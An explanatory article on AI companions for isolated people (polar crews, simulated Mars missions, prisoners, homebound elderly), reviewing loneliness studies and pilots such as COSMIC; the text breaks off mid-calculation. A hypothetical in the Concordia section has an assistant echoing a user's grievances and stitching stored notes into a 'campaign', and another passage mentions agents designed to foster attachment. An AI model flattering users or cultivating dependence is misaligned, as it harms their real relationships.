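# Conversational AI for people in prolonged isolation

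## Isolation, loneliness and what a conversational assistant can supply

A conversational assistant is software that holds a conversation in text or speech, on a phone, screen or robot. When a firm or public agency offers one for company, it is usually called a "companion". Its possible users include people who live for months or years without ordinary human company, such as winter crews at polar stations, volunteers in simulated space missions, prisoners in solitary confinement, and old people who cannot leave home. Unlike most users, they cannot leave where they are, but they can get an answer from the assistant at any time.

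An 84-year-old woman who can no longer manage the stairs of her building might see a care worker on Tuesdays and Fridays and get a call from her son on Sundays. The assistant on her kitchen table can talk at any hour, for as long as she likes. It may fill hours when nobody would have spoken to her, but over a winter it may also shorten the Sunday call or give the care agency a reason to drop the Friday visit. How the assistant should behave with her, and when its support becomes an unhealthy substitute for people, depend partly on what she lacks to begin with.

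### Isolated, lonely, or both

Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, which an outsider could count. Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the contact they have and the contact they want. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from this gap and isolation as an objective lack of connections.

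Isolation and loneliness can each occur without the other. A widower on a remote farm who sees a neighbour once a week, and wants no more, is isolated but not lonely. A cook at a polar station who eats every meal with eleven colleagues, but can't tell any of them that his marriage is failing, is lonely despite the company. Among older people, isolation seems to be more common than loneliness. WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people* estimates that about one in four are isolated and one in ten are lonely.

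Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020), in *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, grouped about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85 by whether they were socially isolated, lonely, both or neither. About 75% were neither, 15.6% were only isolated, 6.7% were only lonely, and 3% were both. About half of the people who were only isolated wanted more social activity, as did about half of those who were neither, compared with two thirds of lonely people, whether or not they were isolated. About 18 months later, 33% of those who were only lonely reported high psychological distress, compared with 13% of those who were only isolated. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and earlier depression, people who were only isolated did no worse than people who were neither.

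This finding should not reassure anyone about prison cells, because participants counted as isolated with two points out of five, which someone could score by living alone and meeting friends only every few months. The sample also left out residents of long-term care. Much also depends on whether the person had any say in being alone. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention*, a trial protocol on chronic loneliness, identifies perceived control over time spent alone as one of the factors that determine whether being alone distresses people.

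More contact does not reliably cure loneliness. Freak-Poli, Kung and colleagues (2022), in *Social Isolation, Social Support, and Loneliness Profiles Before and After Spousal Death*, followed 749 Australians through the death of a husband or wife. Afterwards, the widowed people met friends and relatives more often than before, but they were lonelier. The extra visits did not replace the person they had lost.

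The sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished emotional loneliness, which comes from lacking a close confidant or partner, from social loneliness, which comes from lacking a wider circle. Van Tilburg (2020) sets out and tests this distinction in *Social, Emotional, and Existential Loneliness*. *The Structure of Social Networks* gives the newly widowed as a typical case of emotional loneliness and people who have just moved to a new city as a typical case of social loneliness. Questionnaires can separate the two. "I miss having a really close friend" measures emotional loneliness, and "There are enough people I feel close to", scored in reverse, measures social loneliness. Among 1,316 older Dutch people, van Tilburg found that emotional loneliness was the type most closely related to responses to direct statements such as "I feel lonely". So when people call themselves lonely, they seem mostly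 to mean that they lack a confidant.

A conversational assistant can at least imitate a confidant, but it is much harder to see how one program could replace a circle of friends who also know each other.

### Measuring loneliness, and a change in it

Most studies of assistants measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The current version has 20 questions, printed in full in SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, and people answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Eleven questions describe loneliness, for example "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" The other nine describe its opposite, for example "How often do you feel part of a group of friends?", and for these the scorer subtracts the answer from five. The total therefore ranges from 20 to 80 (*Beyond contextual stressors*, a paper on prison officers), and a higher total means more loneliness. Someone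 who answers "sometimes" (3) to every question scores 11 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 51.

No score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale marks the point at which loneliness becomes a clinical problem. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older adults in Mexico City, reports proposed bands of 20 to 34 for low loneliness, 35 to 49 for moderate, 50 to 64 for moderately high and 65 to 80 for high. Scores are fairly consistent over time, though. The psychologist Daniel Russell, who developed the scale, reported in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) that scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others.

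The UCLA Loneliness Scale is awkward to use with people in confinement for two reasons. Researchers usually treat it as a single dimension, so the total score does not show whether a person lacks a confidant or a wider circle of friends. Some of its wording also becomes ambiguous when the respondent has a chatbot. Taken literally, "How often do you feel that there are people you can talk to?" excludes the chatbot, but "How often do you feel that you can find companionship when you want it?" may not. A score could fall because a person feels less alone or because they have started to count the chatbot as companionship, and it isn't obvious that these are the same.

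A fall in loneliness scores can have several causes. Suppose a charity gives twenty people an assistant in January, and by May their average score has dropped from 50 to 46. This is a pre–post study, which measures the same people before and after, with no comparison group. The assistant may have caused the four-point drop, but so may longer days or the company of the researcher who visited to install it. People also tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have drifted back towards their usual level without any help.

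In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to get the assistant or to go without it or wait. Both groups fill in the same forms over the same period. If loneliness scores fall by three points in the group without the assistant and four in the group with it, the assistant's estimated effect is one point. Participants still know which group they are in, which may affect their answers, but randomisation rules out most other explanations for the difference. Researchers can randomly assign access to an assistant even though they cannot randomly assign who goes to prison or loses the use of their legs.

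*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies with older people, including three randomised trials. Too few studies had usable comparison groups, so the review could only pool before-and-after changes. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, a mild to moderate improvement, but that figure includes the effects of anything else that changed in participants' lives during the studies. None of the 17 measured social isolation with a validated scale. This is the more serious gap for judging whether assistants replace human contact, because a participant could have become less lonely while seeing fewer people, and a loneliness score alone would not show it.

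### Four settings

People in prolonged isolation have little in common except that they cannot leave. A winter-over is a stay at a polar station through the dark months, when no one can arrive or depart. An analog mission is a simulated space mission on Earth, in which a crew stays inside a habitat for days to months. The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules on the treatment of prisoners define solitary confinement as holding someone for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. The table describes the typical case of each, but individual stations, prisons and households vary.

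| | Polar winter-over | Analog mission | Solitary confinement | Old person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen or imposed | Chosen, but with no way out until spring | Chosen, and a volunteer can usually quit | Imposed | Mostly imposed by frailty, illness or bereavement |
| Alone or in a group | Small crew, about 12 at Concordia Station | Small crew | Alone | Alone, or with a partner |
| End | Known: about nine months at Concordia | Known: typically two weeks to three months | Often unknown to the prisoner | Unknown, and often there is none |
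| Reachable human contact | Crewmates all day; home by satellite link | Crewmates; mission control and family, as the simulation's rules allow | Staff, brief and through a door; calls or visits where the prison permits them | Care workers, relatives, neighbours, the telephone |
| Who controls the channel and can read it | The station's operator runs the link | The organisers, who may record it for research | The prison and its phone contractor, who can usually monitor it | The user or family, the company behind the service, sometimes the agency that pays |

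Crews in simulations and at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau, look alike but differ in whether they can be rescued. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most simulations help can reach the crew in an emergency. A volunteer who finds a simulation unbearable can also leave. At Concordia, no aircraft can land during the polar night, and the crew is on its own even in an emergency, according to the European Space Agency's *20 years in Antarctica* (2025).

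The last row of the table is easy to overlook. People tell a confidant things they would not want their employer or jailer to read, and in three of the four settings the employer, the researcher or the jailer controls the communication line. The prisoner has the most to lose from this. The old woman at home has more freedom, though she may not know which company keeps her conversations, or that the agency paying for the device might receive reports on how she is doing.

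### What present assistants can and cannot do

Current assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fitting replies. A user can move from the weather to a dead brother to a chess problem without a designer having planned for any of these topics. Most of the published trials tested something more limited. The devices that Satake and colleagues reviewed offered riddles, reminders, songs, video calls and encouragement to exercise, and only one of the 17 studies used a large language model. The older results may therefore understate how much good or harm a current assistant can do.

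Memory of earlier conversations is a separate component. The service stores notes or transcripts and gives the relevant ones to the model when the next conversation begins, so that it can follow up on, for example, a hospital appointment the user mentioned. The company can delete or alter these records, and an error in them will keep recurring in later conversations.

An assistant can also start a conversation if the software around the model triggers it on a timer or when a sensor detects movement in the kitchen. It can use that conversation to encourage someone to call their sister or to spend another hour with the device. *Reducing Patient Loneliness With Artificial Agents* (Loveys, Fricchione and colleagues, 2019) suggested that agents should propose the next meeting themselves, imitating the calls that young mammals use to keep their mothers close, so that patients would form an attachment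 to them.

People with poor internet connections can still use some conversational assistants. Some developers publish their models for download, and the smaller ones can run on a computer inside a station or habitat with no link to the outside, with some loss of quality. Other assistants work over an ordinary phone line, so the caller needs neither a screen nor the internet. One program turns the caller's speech into text, the model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

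Conversational assistants supply neither touch nor shared risk. A crewmate depends on the same generator as the user and will be just as cold if it fails, while the assistant has nothing at stake. The assistant also can't help physically. It can call an ambulance if the line works, but it can't lift someone off a bathroom floor. Robots make up for the lack of touch a little, since a user can stroke a furry one such as Paro, a mechanical baby seal.

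The Canadian survey gives a rough idea of how much these limits matter. It asked about four kinds of support, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Menec and colleagues compared people who were both isolated and lonely with people who were neither, allowing for income and health. The gap was widest for affection ("someone who hugs you"), at 0.96 points, followed by practical help, such as someone to look after you if you were confined to bed (0.87), pleasant company (0.74) and emotional support, which includes having someone who will listen (0.60). Assistants are best at listening, which falls under the smallest of these four gaps, though that gap was still real.

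In *Digital loneliness* (2024), the philosopher Kerrin Jacobs accepts that an AI companion can give a lonely person a basic feeling of connection, but argues that lonely people miss recognition, or mattering to somebody else, and that software offers only the illusion of it. On this view, the companion prolongs the loneliness it appears to relieve. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and applies most strongly to users who could get recognition from people but stop looking for it. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) is more open to chatbots. It notes their growing role, especially for people who can't leave home, and calls for research into which tools help and which may harm.

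### Two forms of substitution

Anyone who claims that an assistant replaces people needs to specify which people. A cook wintering in Antarctica cannot have dinner with his sister in July, with or without an assistant. Reachable contact is the human contact a person could have in their current situation, such as a crewmate, a weekly call or a visiting care worker. Talking to an assistant at three in the morning, when everyone within reach is asleep, does not reduce that contact.

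Substitution by the user means that an isolated person gives up human contact they could still have and talks to the assistant instead. For example, a cook might start taking his meals to his bunk to talk to the assistant on a tablet, or an old woman might stop answering her Sunday phone call.

Substitution by the institution happens when those who owe a person human contact provide less of it because an assistant is available. For example, a care agency might drop its Friday visit, or a prison might cut its counsellor's hours. This can happen without the user's choice, or even over their objection.

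Loveys and colleagues wanted artificial agents to be "additive and not substitutive" to human support, and many designers would agree. That aim applies to both forms of substitution, but a designer has some influence over how the cook spends evenings and almost none over the agency's budget.

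## A winter at Concordia Station in Antarctica

Concordia Station is 3,200 metres up on the Antarctic ice, 560 kilometres from the nearest other station, and nobody can reach it between mid-February and mid-November. The winter crew still has plenty of human contact, because its members share one canteen, one gym and a few common rooms. The average temperature is −51 °C, so they can rarely go outside to get away from each other.

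In a crew that researchers tracked with sensors, members reported more conflict and mistrust in the weeks when they saw more of one another. This suggests that lack of company is not the only way polar isolation harms people.

### Twelve people with sensors

Cantisani and colleagues followed one twelve-member crew through a ten-month stay. All the members were French or Italian except one, who was from another European country. Two people left for medical reasons after the first round of data collection, and two others replaced them.

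For two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, everyone wore a small radio sensor on the chest during the day. The sensors recorded when two people were face to face within about 1 to 1.5 metres, and wall sensors showed which rooms they met in. At the end of each two weeks, the crew filled in questionnaires about that period. The questionnaires measured loneliness on the UCLA scale and paranoid thoughts on two other scales. One covered "ideas of reference", the belief that others are watching or discussing you, and included the statement "I spent time thinking about crew members gossiping about me." The other covered "persecutory ideation", the belief that others mean you harm. The crew also rated the team's cohesion, its conflicts and their own performance.

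The table gives the trend the researchers fitted to each measure, apparently as the change per round of questionnaires, and the range of values that fits the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Possible scores | Change per round | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | +2.42 | 0.85 to 4.01 |
| Ideas of reference | 16 to 80 | +1.35 | 0.07 to 3.11 |
| Persecutory ideation | 16 to 80 | +2.35 | 0.33 to 4.52 |
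| Conflict | 1 to 5 | +0.35 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| Cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 | −0.59 to −0.27 |
| Own performance | 1 to 5 | −0.24 | −0.48 to −0.07 |

On that reading, loneliness rose by about seven points over the winter, even though the crew ate together every day. Cohesion fell by more than a point on a five-point scale.

The evidence on paranoid thoughts is weaker than the evidence on loneliness and cohesion. A simpler test across all four rounds found no significant change in either kind of paranoid thought. After looking at the graphs, the researchers compared months 3 and 6 and found that ideas of reference had risen from 18.5 to 22.4 (p = 0.03). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. One person scored above 40 on both scales, which counts as severe, but the rise remained when the researchers left that person out. Sebastian Walther, the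 psychiatrist who initiated the project, told The Star (*Prolonged isolation fosters paranoia and mistrust, finds Antarctic study*, 2026) that the group showed clear paranoia, but far removed from the delusions of severe mental illness.

### More contact, more friction

The researchers compared each person's total contact time in each round with that person's average over the winter. In rounds when people had more close contact than usual, they tended to report more conflict, more paranoid thoughts, less cohesion and worse performance. Loneliness may also have been higher in those rounds (p = 0.06), and there was no sign that extra contact relieved it.

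This has several possible explanations. Crowding may wear people down, or people who feel uneasy may seek others out and come away disappointed. Some jobs might also involve both more contact and more conflict. The sensors did not distinguish arguments from friendly chats, or work from free time. The 48 data points also came from only twelve people, so they carry less information than 48 independent observations would.

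It is unclear whether the crew spent more or less time together as the winter went on. The sensor results show daily contact falling between months 1 and 9, but the discussion in the same paper describes it as rising. Missing data may contribute to the uncertainty. About 40% of the daily records from people's sensors contained no contact, compared with about 10% for the sensors on the walls. The station doctor noticed that some crew members deliberately took their sensors off, sometimes while withdrawing from the others. The data are therefore likely to be least complete for the people and days that matter most to a study of withdrawal.

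The crew also split by nationality, with French and Italian members spending more of their time with their compatriots, most clearly in month 9. Language is the obvious reason, but Cantisani and colleagues note that scientists and technicians may also have formed separate groups. In the University of Bern's *Lonely and suspicious*, Walther warned that such subgroups, together with mistrust and conflict, could become a safety problem in an emergency.

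### What one crew can show

Because the study compared the same people at different times, it gives decent evidence that this crew became lonelier and more quarrelsome. It cannot identify the cause, since darkness, altitude, poor sleep and the other eleven people all affected each crew member at once, and there was no comparison group. The results also cannot be used to predict what the next crew will be like. The twelve crew members lived together, so their answers about how well the team got on were not independent, and one difficult colleague could lower everybody's score. Cantisani and colleagues accept this, describing their study as an "n of 1" at the level of the group.

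Other winters at Concordia suggest that the crew matters a good deal. Le Morvan de Sequeira, Bosch Bruguera and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a long-term isolated, confined and extreme environment in Antarctica*, followed 36 people across three winters. Well-being generally dropped in midwinter, when homesickness peaked, and partly recovered towards the end. But the pattern differed between the three crews, even though they lived in the same building and climate. The station doctors, who also rated each crew member every month, generally thought people were doing better than they themselves reported. If even a doctor who lives with the crew misses some of the strain, a private conversation with an assistant might reveal problems that nobody else at the station hears about.

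### Winter-over syndrome and psychological hibernation

Doctors and psychologists had described problems during polar winters long before anyone wore a sensor. They call the usual combination of low mood, poor sleep and difficulty adapting "winter-over syndrome". *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) reports that these complaints account for 60% of all diagnoses on the continent. Researchers have proposed three causes, which could act together: months of darkness that upset sleep and mood, changes in thyroid function in the cold, and how people experience a long stay as it passes.

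Sandal and colleagues studied 27 people from two earlier Concordia crews. Every month the participants reported their mood and how often they used four ways of coping: solving the problem, distracting themselves or relaxing, avoiding the problem, and comforting themselves by thinking, for example, that things could be worse. They also kept a sleep diary. Use of all four ways of coping fell in midwinter, although the researchers had expected active problem solving to fall and avoidance to rise. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm also dipped, while negative feelings stayed low all winter.

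The researchers called this pattern "psychological hibernation" and suggested that it might be a healthy way to cope. Nathan Smith, one of the three, said in Paxton's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds* that people who can't control their conditions, but know that things will improve, may cut back on coping to save energy. That would make sense at Concordia, where the crew can't make the sun return any sooner.

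There are reasons to doubt that this hibernation was healthy, some of which Sandal and colleagues raise themselves. Participants may have been reluctant to admit distress, which would also keep the negative scores low. Mental detachment can be a symptom of burnout as well as a form of rest. The argument also depends on people recovering from the hibernation, and their recovery was uneven. Over the last five months, positive feelings and comforting thoughts increased, but active problem solving hardly did.

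This uncertainty makes it hard to say how a good assistant would respond in July to a user who has become quiet and flat. If the user is hibernating, an assistant that keeps proposing hobbies and goals could be a nuisance or worse. If the user is depressed, chatting pleasantly about the weather every evening could help the depression go unnoticed. The user's messages might look much the same in both cases.

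### The third-quarter phenomenon

Psychologists have also long suspected that people in isolation do worst just after the halfway point, however long the stay. Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning named this the "third-quarter phenomenon" in 1991, after reports that bad feeling, accidents, assaults and absences from work increased during that period of polar missions. The usual explanation is that people reach the middle and realise they still have half their stay left.

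The best support for a third-quarter decline in mood comes from diaries. *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova, 2021) describes an analysis of the journals of 20 astronauts on the International Space Station, 14 of whom became more negative in the third quarter. The analyst judged this from graphs and reported no statistical tests. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) reports that only three of seven teams in comparable settings reported more negative feelings in the third quarter.

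Larger and more careful comparisons mostly find no third-quarter drop in mood. Kanas and colleagues report no significant change in mood from one quarter to another among 30 astronauts and cosmonauts on the Mir and International Space Stations. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (Hawkes and Norris, 2017) combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found no peak in negative mood in the third quarter. In Antarctica, the third quarter of a winter stay also roughly coincides with the darkest and coldest months, so a slump then could come from the dark and cold rather than from how far into the stay people are.

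A midwinter dip in good mood seems fairly well supported, at least at Concordia, but a general third-quarter slump does not. Bechtel and Berning themselves warned that people who know about the phenomenon may produce it because researchers expect it. An assistant could create the same expectation. Its training data very likely included popular articles about the third-quarter slump, and if it tells a tired cook in August that everyone struggles around now, the cook may expect to struggle too.

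### Relief or withdrawal

Sandal and colleagues list the main strains of a winter stay, which include little privacy, monotonous surroundings and a lack of social variety. More time with the same eleven people would not fix any of these, but an assistant could help with some. By midwinter the crew members have heard one another's stories several times, while the assistant can talk about Byzantine history or argue about football. They can also tell it things they don't want repeated to the rest of the crew, provided that the station's operator can't read the conversations.

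Wanting to be alone at a station is often healthy. RNZ's *Ice and Darkness* describes the winter crew at Scott Base, New Zealand's station on the Antarctic coast, where staff can book a night in a hut about five kilometres away. Blaise Pehi-Neho, the base's paramedic and cleaner, recalled falling in love with the winter as she walked there alone under the stars. This wasn't withdrawal, because she came back after a night. An evening in a cabin with an assistant could be the same kind of break, or it could be the first of sixty evenings that someone spends away from the common room. At Concordia, this would happen when crew members were already growing more distant from one another.

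Suppose an Italian glaciologist spends every night in June in her cabin, complaining to an AI assistant about a French mechanic who keeps moving her equipment in the workshop. Tonight he said something in French at dinner, the others laughed, and she is fairly sure it was about her.

Complaining to the assistant may do her good, because she can be unfair without hurting anyone she has to eat with until November. If the assistant asks what the mechanic said, she may realise that she missed the joke. She sleeps better, asks the mechanic for a shelf of her own in the morning, and hardly mentions him by July.

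Complaining to the assistant could also make things worse. The assistant has only her account of the mechanic, and if it agrees with her, it tells her each night that she is right. When she complains about the joke on 20 June, it may bring up the equipment from 3 June from its stored notes, making separate annoyances look like a campaign. The mechanic may also be complaining about her to his own assistant in French. Because she feels better after each conversation, she may never raise the shelf with him or the station leader, who could settle it in five minutes.

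A usage log would record the same twenty minutes a night in both versions. They differ in what the assistant writes back and whether she ever talks to the mechanic. Nobody seems to have tested either outcome at a station, but the Concordia results give some reason to worry about the second. The crew there was prone to this same suspicion about what others were saying and was already dividing by language.

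### Satellite internet

Most research on polar winters describes people who had far less contact with home than crews can have now. The two crews that Sandal and colleagues studied had a satellite telephone, restricted email and no internet. The crew in the 2026 study had a limited connection, which Cantisani and colleagues think may have eased the loneliness somewhat.

In March 2023 staff at Scott Base installed Starlink, which uses large numbers of satellites in low orbit. Antarctica New Zealand expected it to make the connection about ten times faster (*Starlink for Scott Base*, 2023). The 17 people wintering there could make video calls home and deal with their bills from their own phones. According to RNZ, they could now call from their bedrooms instead of having to book a conference room. The winter base leader, Greg Kukutai, reported better morale and less isolation.

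Within a couple of weeks, the crew had also voted to ban phones at meals. Kukutai explained that everyone eats together and uses the time to check in with each other, which happens less when people are looking at screens. This is one station's experience, told by the agency that runs it, but it clearly shows a crew noticing that a link to the outside was starting to reduce their contact with each other and acting early.

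Other stations may have had a harder time. In *Allegra Rosenberg on how to talk to the end of the world*, Rosenberg, a journalist who reported on Starlink in Antarctica, told Hickey that people can now isolate themselves with their phones, whereas before they had to take part in station life. She also described a change in station culture that few people would discuss on the record. This evidence is thin, but it fits what the Scott Base crew saw at their table.

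Faster internet also changes which human contact an assistant might replace. On a station with one satellite telephone, a cook who talks to an assistant late in the evening gives up, at most, the company of whoever is still in the common room. If he can video-call his sister from his bunk, he may be talking to the assistant when he would otherwise have called her.

### AI at polar stations so far

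As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a companion chatbot deployed at a polar station. UC Santa Barbara's *New frontiers for well-being in Antarctica and isolated spaces* describes the closest thing, an experiment with generated images at St. Kliment Ohridski, a Bulgarian base on Livingston Island. The researchers interviewed crew members about their memories and preferences, and software used the interviews to generate changing pictures for them. Some pictures showed natural landscapes, and others showed abstract patterns based on those landscapes. To compare the two, the researchers collected questionnaires and measured brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance.

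The team reported, without giving figures, that the questionnaires suggested a benefit. It was still analysing the physical measurements. The pictures were also meant to relieve monotony, so even a good result would be weak evidence that conversation helped.

People in Antarctica may be talking to chatbots even without a formal deployment. Anyone at Scott Base with a phone and a Starlink connection can presumably open the same assistants as people in Auckland. If winter crews already use them for company, no researcher is measuring the effects, and their station leaders may not know.

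## Companion software in simulated space missions

The winter crew at Scott Base can video-call home from their bedrooms, but a crew on Mars will never be able to, because radio signals cannot travel faster than light. Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, puts Mars between 34 million and 250 million miles from Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit. A signal therefore takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. At the greatest distance, an astronaut who asks her husband a question will wait about 45 minutes for the answer, even if he replies at once.

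In a NASA simulation of a Mars mission, four volunteers spent 378 days in a 1,700-square-foot habitat in Houston, which they left on 31 October 2026. They could email their families as often as they liked but had no real-time calls with family or friends, according to *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026). The commander, Ross Elder, told Kluger that adding a thumbs-up emoji to a message would delay it by another four minutes.

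The delay also rules out ordinary therapy with someone on Earth. Smith (2024), in *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment*, describes studies in which voice delays of a fraction of a second to five minutes caused problems such as confusion, stress and errors. Smith suspects that the effects would be worse in an emotional conversation. A crewmate could train as a therapist, but would have to keep working and eating with the patient whatever came up in the sessions. The space station's psychiatric drugs were chosen on the assumption that a severely ill astronaut could return to Earth quickly, but the journey from Mars would take months.

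Astronauts on such a mission can still exchange letters and recorded video with their families. An onboard assistant could help an astronaut write a better letter. It could also make letters seem hardly worth the trouble, because it replies in two seconds, while a spouse's answer takes 45 minutes.

### Support from crewmates and from home

In *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied 64 volunteers in simulated missions. Of these, 52 spent 45 days in a NASA habitat in Houston. The other 12 were in a facility in Moscow, where one crew of six spent 120 days and another spent 240. The organisers restricted contact with the outside and, for part of each mission, delayed communications by up to five minutes each way. The Houston crews had one private family conference a week, by voice and text only.

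Every 10 to 20 days, the volunteers rated how often they received six kinds of support, such as advice, affection and having someone listen. Forty-four of them answered separately for each of four sources of support. The last column of the table shows the study's fitted daily trends multiplied by 100.

| Source of support | Average score (6 to 42) | Estimated change over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmates | 34.7 | −1.4 |
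| Family, friends and colleagues | 33.4 | −3.4 |
| Organisation running the mission | 27.3 | −3.2 |
| General public | 17.9 | −8.5 |

Support declined from every source, but least from crewmates. In the 120-day mission, ratings of family support fell while ratings of crewmate support rose, as if the crew had begun to rely on each other instead. The 240-day crew showed less sign of this shift.

The volunteers also rated their stress from 0 to 100, usually every morning and evening. Their overall support, across all sources, had no detectable relationship with their stress. But Bell and colleagues found that people who reported more support from crewmates tended to report slightly less stress in the evening. Seven more points of crewmate support, about one standard deviation, went with about three points less stress. They found no such link in the morning, perhaps because the volunteers filled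 in the support questionnaire later in the day. A bad day could also make someone both more stressed and less inclined to think their crewmates had helped.

Bell and colleagues linked crewmates' support to lower evening stress, but they did not run the same test for support from family or from the organisation, which includes mission control. Their study therefore cannot show that crewmates' support matters more than family's.

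At Concordia, more face-to-face time was associated with more conflict, but the sensors could not detect whether people helped each other. Crew members can spend too much time together and still get too little support. An assistant that takes over some of their idle chatter might be harmless or even helpful. But if a crew member regularly turns to it after a bad day, it may displace the support from crewmates that was associated with calmer evenings.

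### Self-help programs and CIMON

Early software for isolated crews offered treatment more than company. In automated psychotherapy, a program takes the user through lessons about a problem such as depression, sets exercises and tracks symptoms with standard questionnaires. Smith cites good results on Earth for many conditions, although people are less likely to finish. In one meta-analysis, 65.1% completed an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, compared with 84.7% of those who saw a therapist in person. Smith suggests that astronauts might persist better than most people because agencies select them for traits that should help, which is plausible but untested.

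A crew of six tried one such program during eight months in a simulated space habitat. They found the parts on conflict and stress particularly helpful, and one of their most common requests was to learn how to use the program to help other crew members. Six people's opinions can't establish that the program worked, but these users wanted software that would make them better company for each other.

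IBM and Airbus developed CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), a talking robot that reached the International Space Station in 2018. It floated around the station, guided astronauts through tasks and answered technical questions. Loeffler (2023), in *Deep space missions will test astronauts' mental health. Could AI companions help?*, calls the results mixed and likens CIMON to a floating smart speaker because it showed so little empathy. A second version followed in 2019, partly to study whether an assistant could reduce crew stress.

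CIMON depended on IBM's computers on the ground, according to Anderson's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. Near Mars, its replies would therefore have taken as long to arrive as replies from a person on Earth.

A companion for a distant crew therefore has to run on board, which until recently meant accepting worse answers. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, built a voice assistant called Harmony, mainly for technical help. Seven volunteers tried it before and during a two-week stay at a simulated Mars base in Utah. The team first set up a language model on the crew's own computer, but used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the mission because it gave faster and more relevant answers. Smaller models have improved much since then, so a crew today would lose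 less by running one on board.

None of this work established whether talking to an AI improves a crew's mood. In *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published up to April 2024 that had measured mood or emotion in space, in similar confinement, or in tests of tools intended for either. They found 19 eligible studies on virtual reality and none on AI.

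### COSMIC at the LunAres station

In *COSMIC*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) describe an AI companion of the same name that is being tested at LunAres, a simulated space base in Poland. A large language model writes its replies, and another program generates an on-screen avatar as it speaks, matching the avatar's face and posture to the tone of the conversation. A short-term memory keeps each session coherent, and a long-term memory stores mission events and personal disclosures from earlier sessions. The developers hope that this "shared history" will build trust. COSMIC can also play relaxation exercises and guide a user through the steps of a simulated spacewalk.

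The developers offer COSMIC for everyday stress and isolation, and say it does not replace professional care. They programmed it not to probe, so the user decides what to talk about. This protects people who want to be left alone, but it could let depression go unnoticed, as can happen with a quiet crew member during a polar winter.

The team has published two differing accounts of its planned study. In the preprint, up to 30 volunteers use COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day during a 14-day mission. In an abstract for the 2026 International Astronautical Congress, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues describe 60 volunteers over 12 months, with sessions of 30 minutes a day. The two versions may reflect different stages of the project.

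According to the preprint, volunteers complete the UCLA Loneliness Scale along with questionnaires on stress, mood, team cohesion and their opinion of COSMIC. The researchers also record sleep and heart rate and interview everyone afterwards. The questions on cohesion are well chosen because a companion could make each person feel better while the crew drifted apart.

For comparison, the team plans to use older data from the University of Central Florida on crews who had no companion. These data could show whether loneliness usually falls during a short mission anyway. But crews from different years can differ in how organisers chose them, what work they did and how well they got on. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues acknowledge the lack of random assignment. Trials with older people have used it, but it would be harder here because one crew member's use of COSMIC could affect the others.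 The researchers would therefore need to assign whole crews, and 60 volunteers would make only ten crews of six.

Because crew members must talk to COSMIC for 20 minutes every day, their use of it also does not show whether they would have chosen to. The requirement ensures that everyone gets a reasonable amount of the treatment, which is useful for testing whether it works but much less useful for finding out whether people come to prefer the software to their crewmates.

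Crew members may also hold back if they doubt that the sessions are private. The COSMIC team replaces names with codes in the transcripts and deletes the audio after transcription. But in a crew of five or six, anyone who knows the mission could probably work out who was complaining about whom. Smith raises the related possibility that astronauts using automated therapy in space may fear that what they type will end up in a personnel file or reach mission planners. Professional astronauts may fear losing their next flight, which is a more serious risk than the embarrassment a LunAres volunteer faces.

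### The pilot results

In a small pilot reported in the preprint, average loneliness on the UCLA scale fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 after it. Both scores are in the range that some researchers call moderate. Average stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0 on a 0-to-40 questionnaire. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues say regular use of COSMIC "is associated with a consistent reduction" in both loneliness and stress.

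The preprint does not state how many people took part in the pilot, but the ratings indicate that there were five. Volunteers rated COSMIC on 16 words, such as "warm" and "creepy", and all 16 averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people answered in whole numbers. The average for "warm" was 2.20 with a standard deviation of 0.45, which four answers of 2 and one of 3 would produce, but no set of ten whole-number answers could.

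If the same five people supplied the loneliness scores, the fall of 3.8 points is very uncertain. The following calculation is not in the preprint, though it uses the preprint's figures. The standard deviation was 5.1 before the mission and 4.8 after it. How much individual changes varied depends on how closely each person's two scores were related, which the preprint does not report. With a correlation of 0.5, a middling assumption, the standard deviation of the changes is

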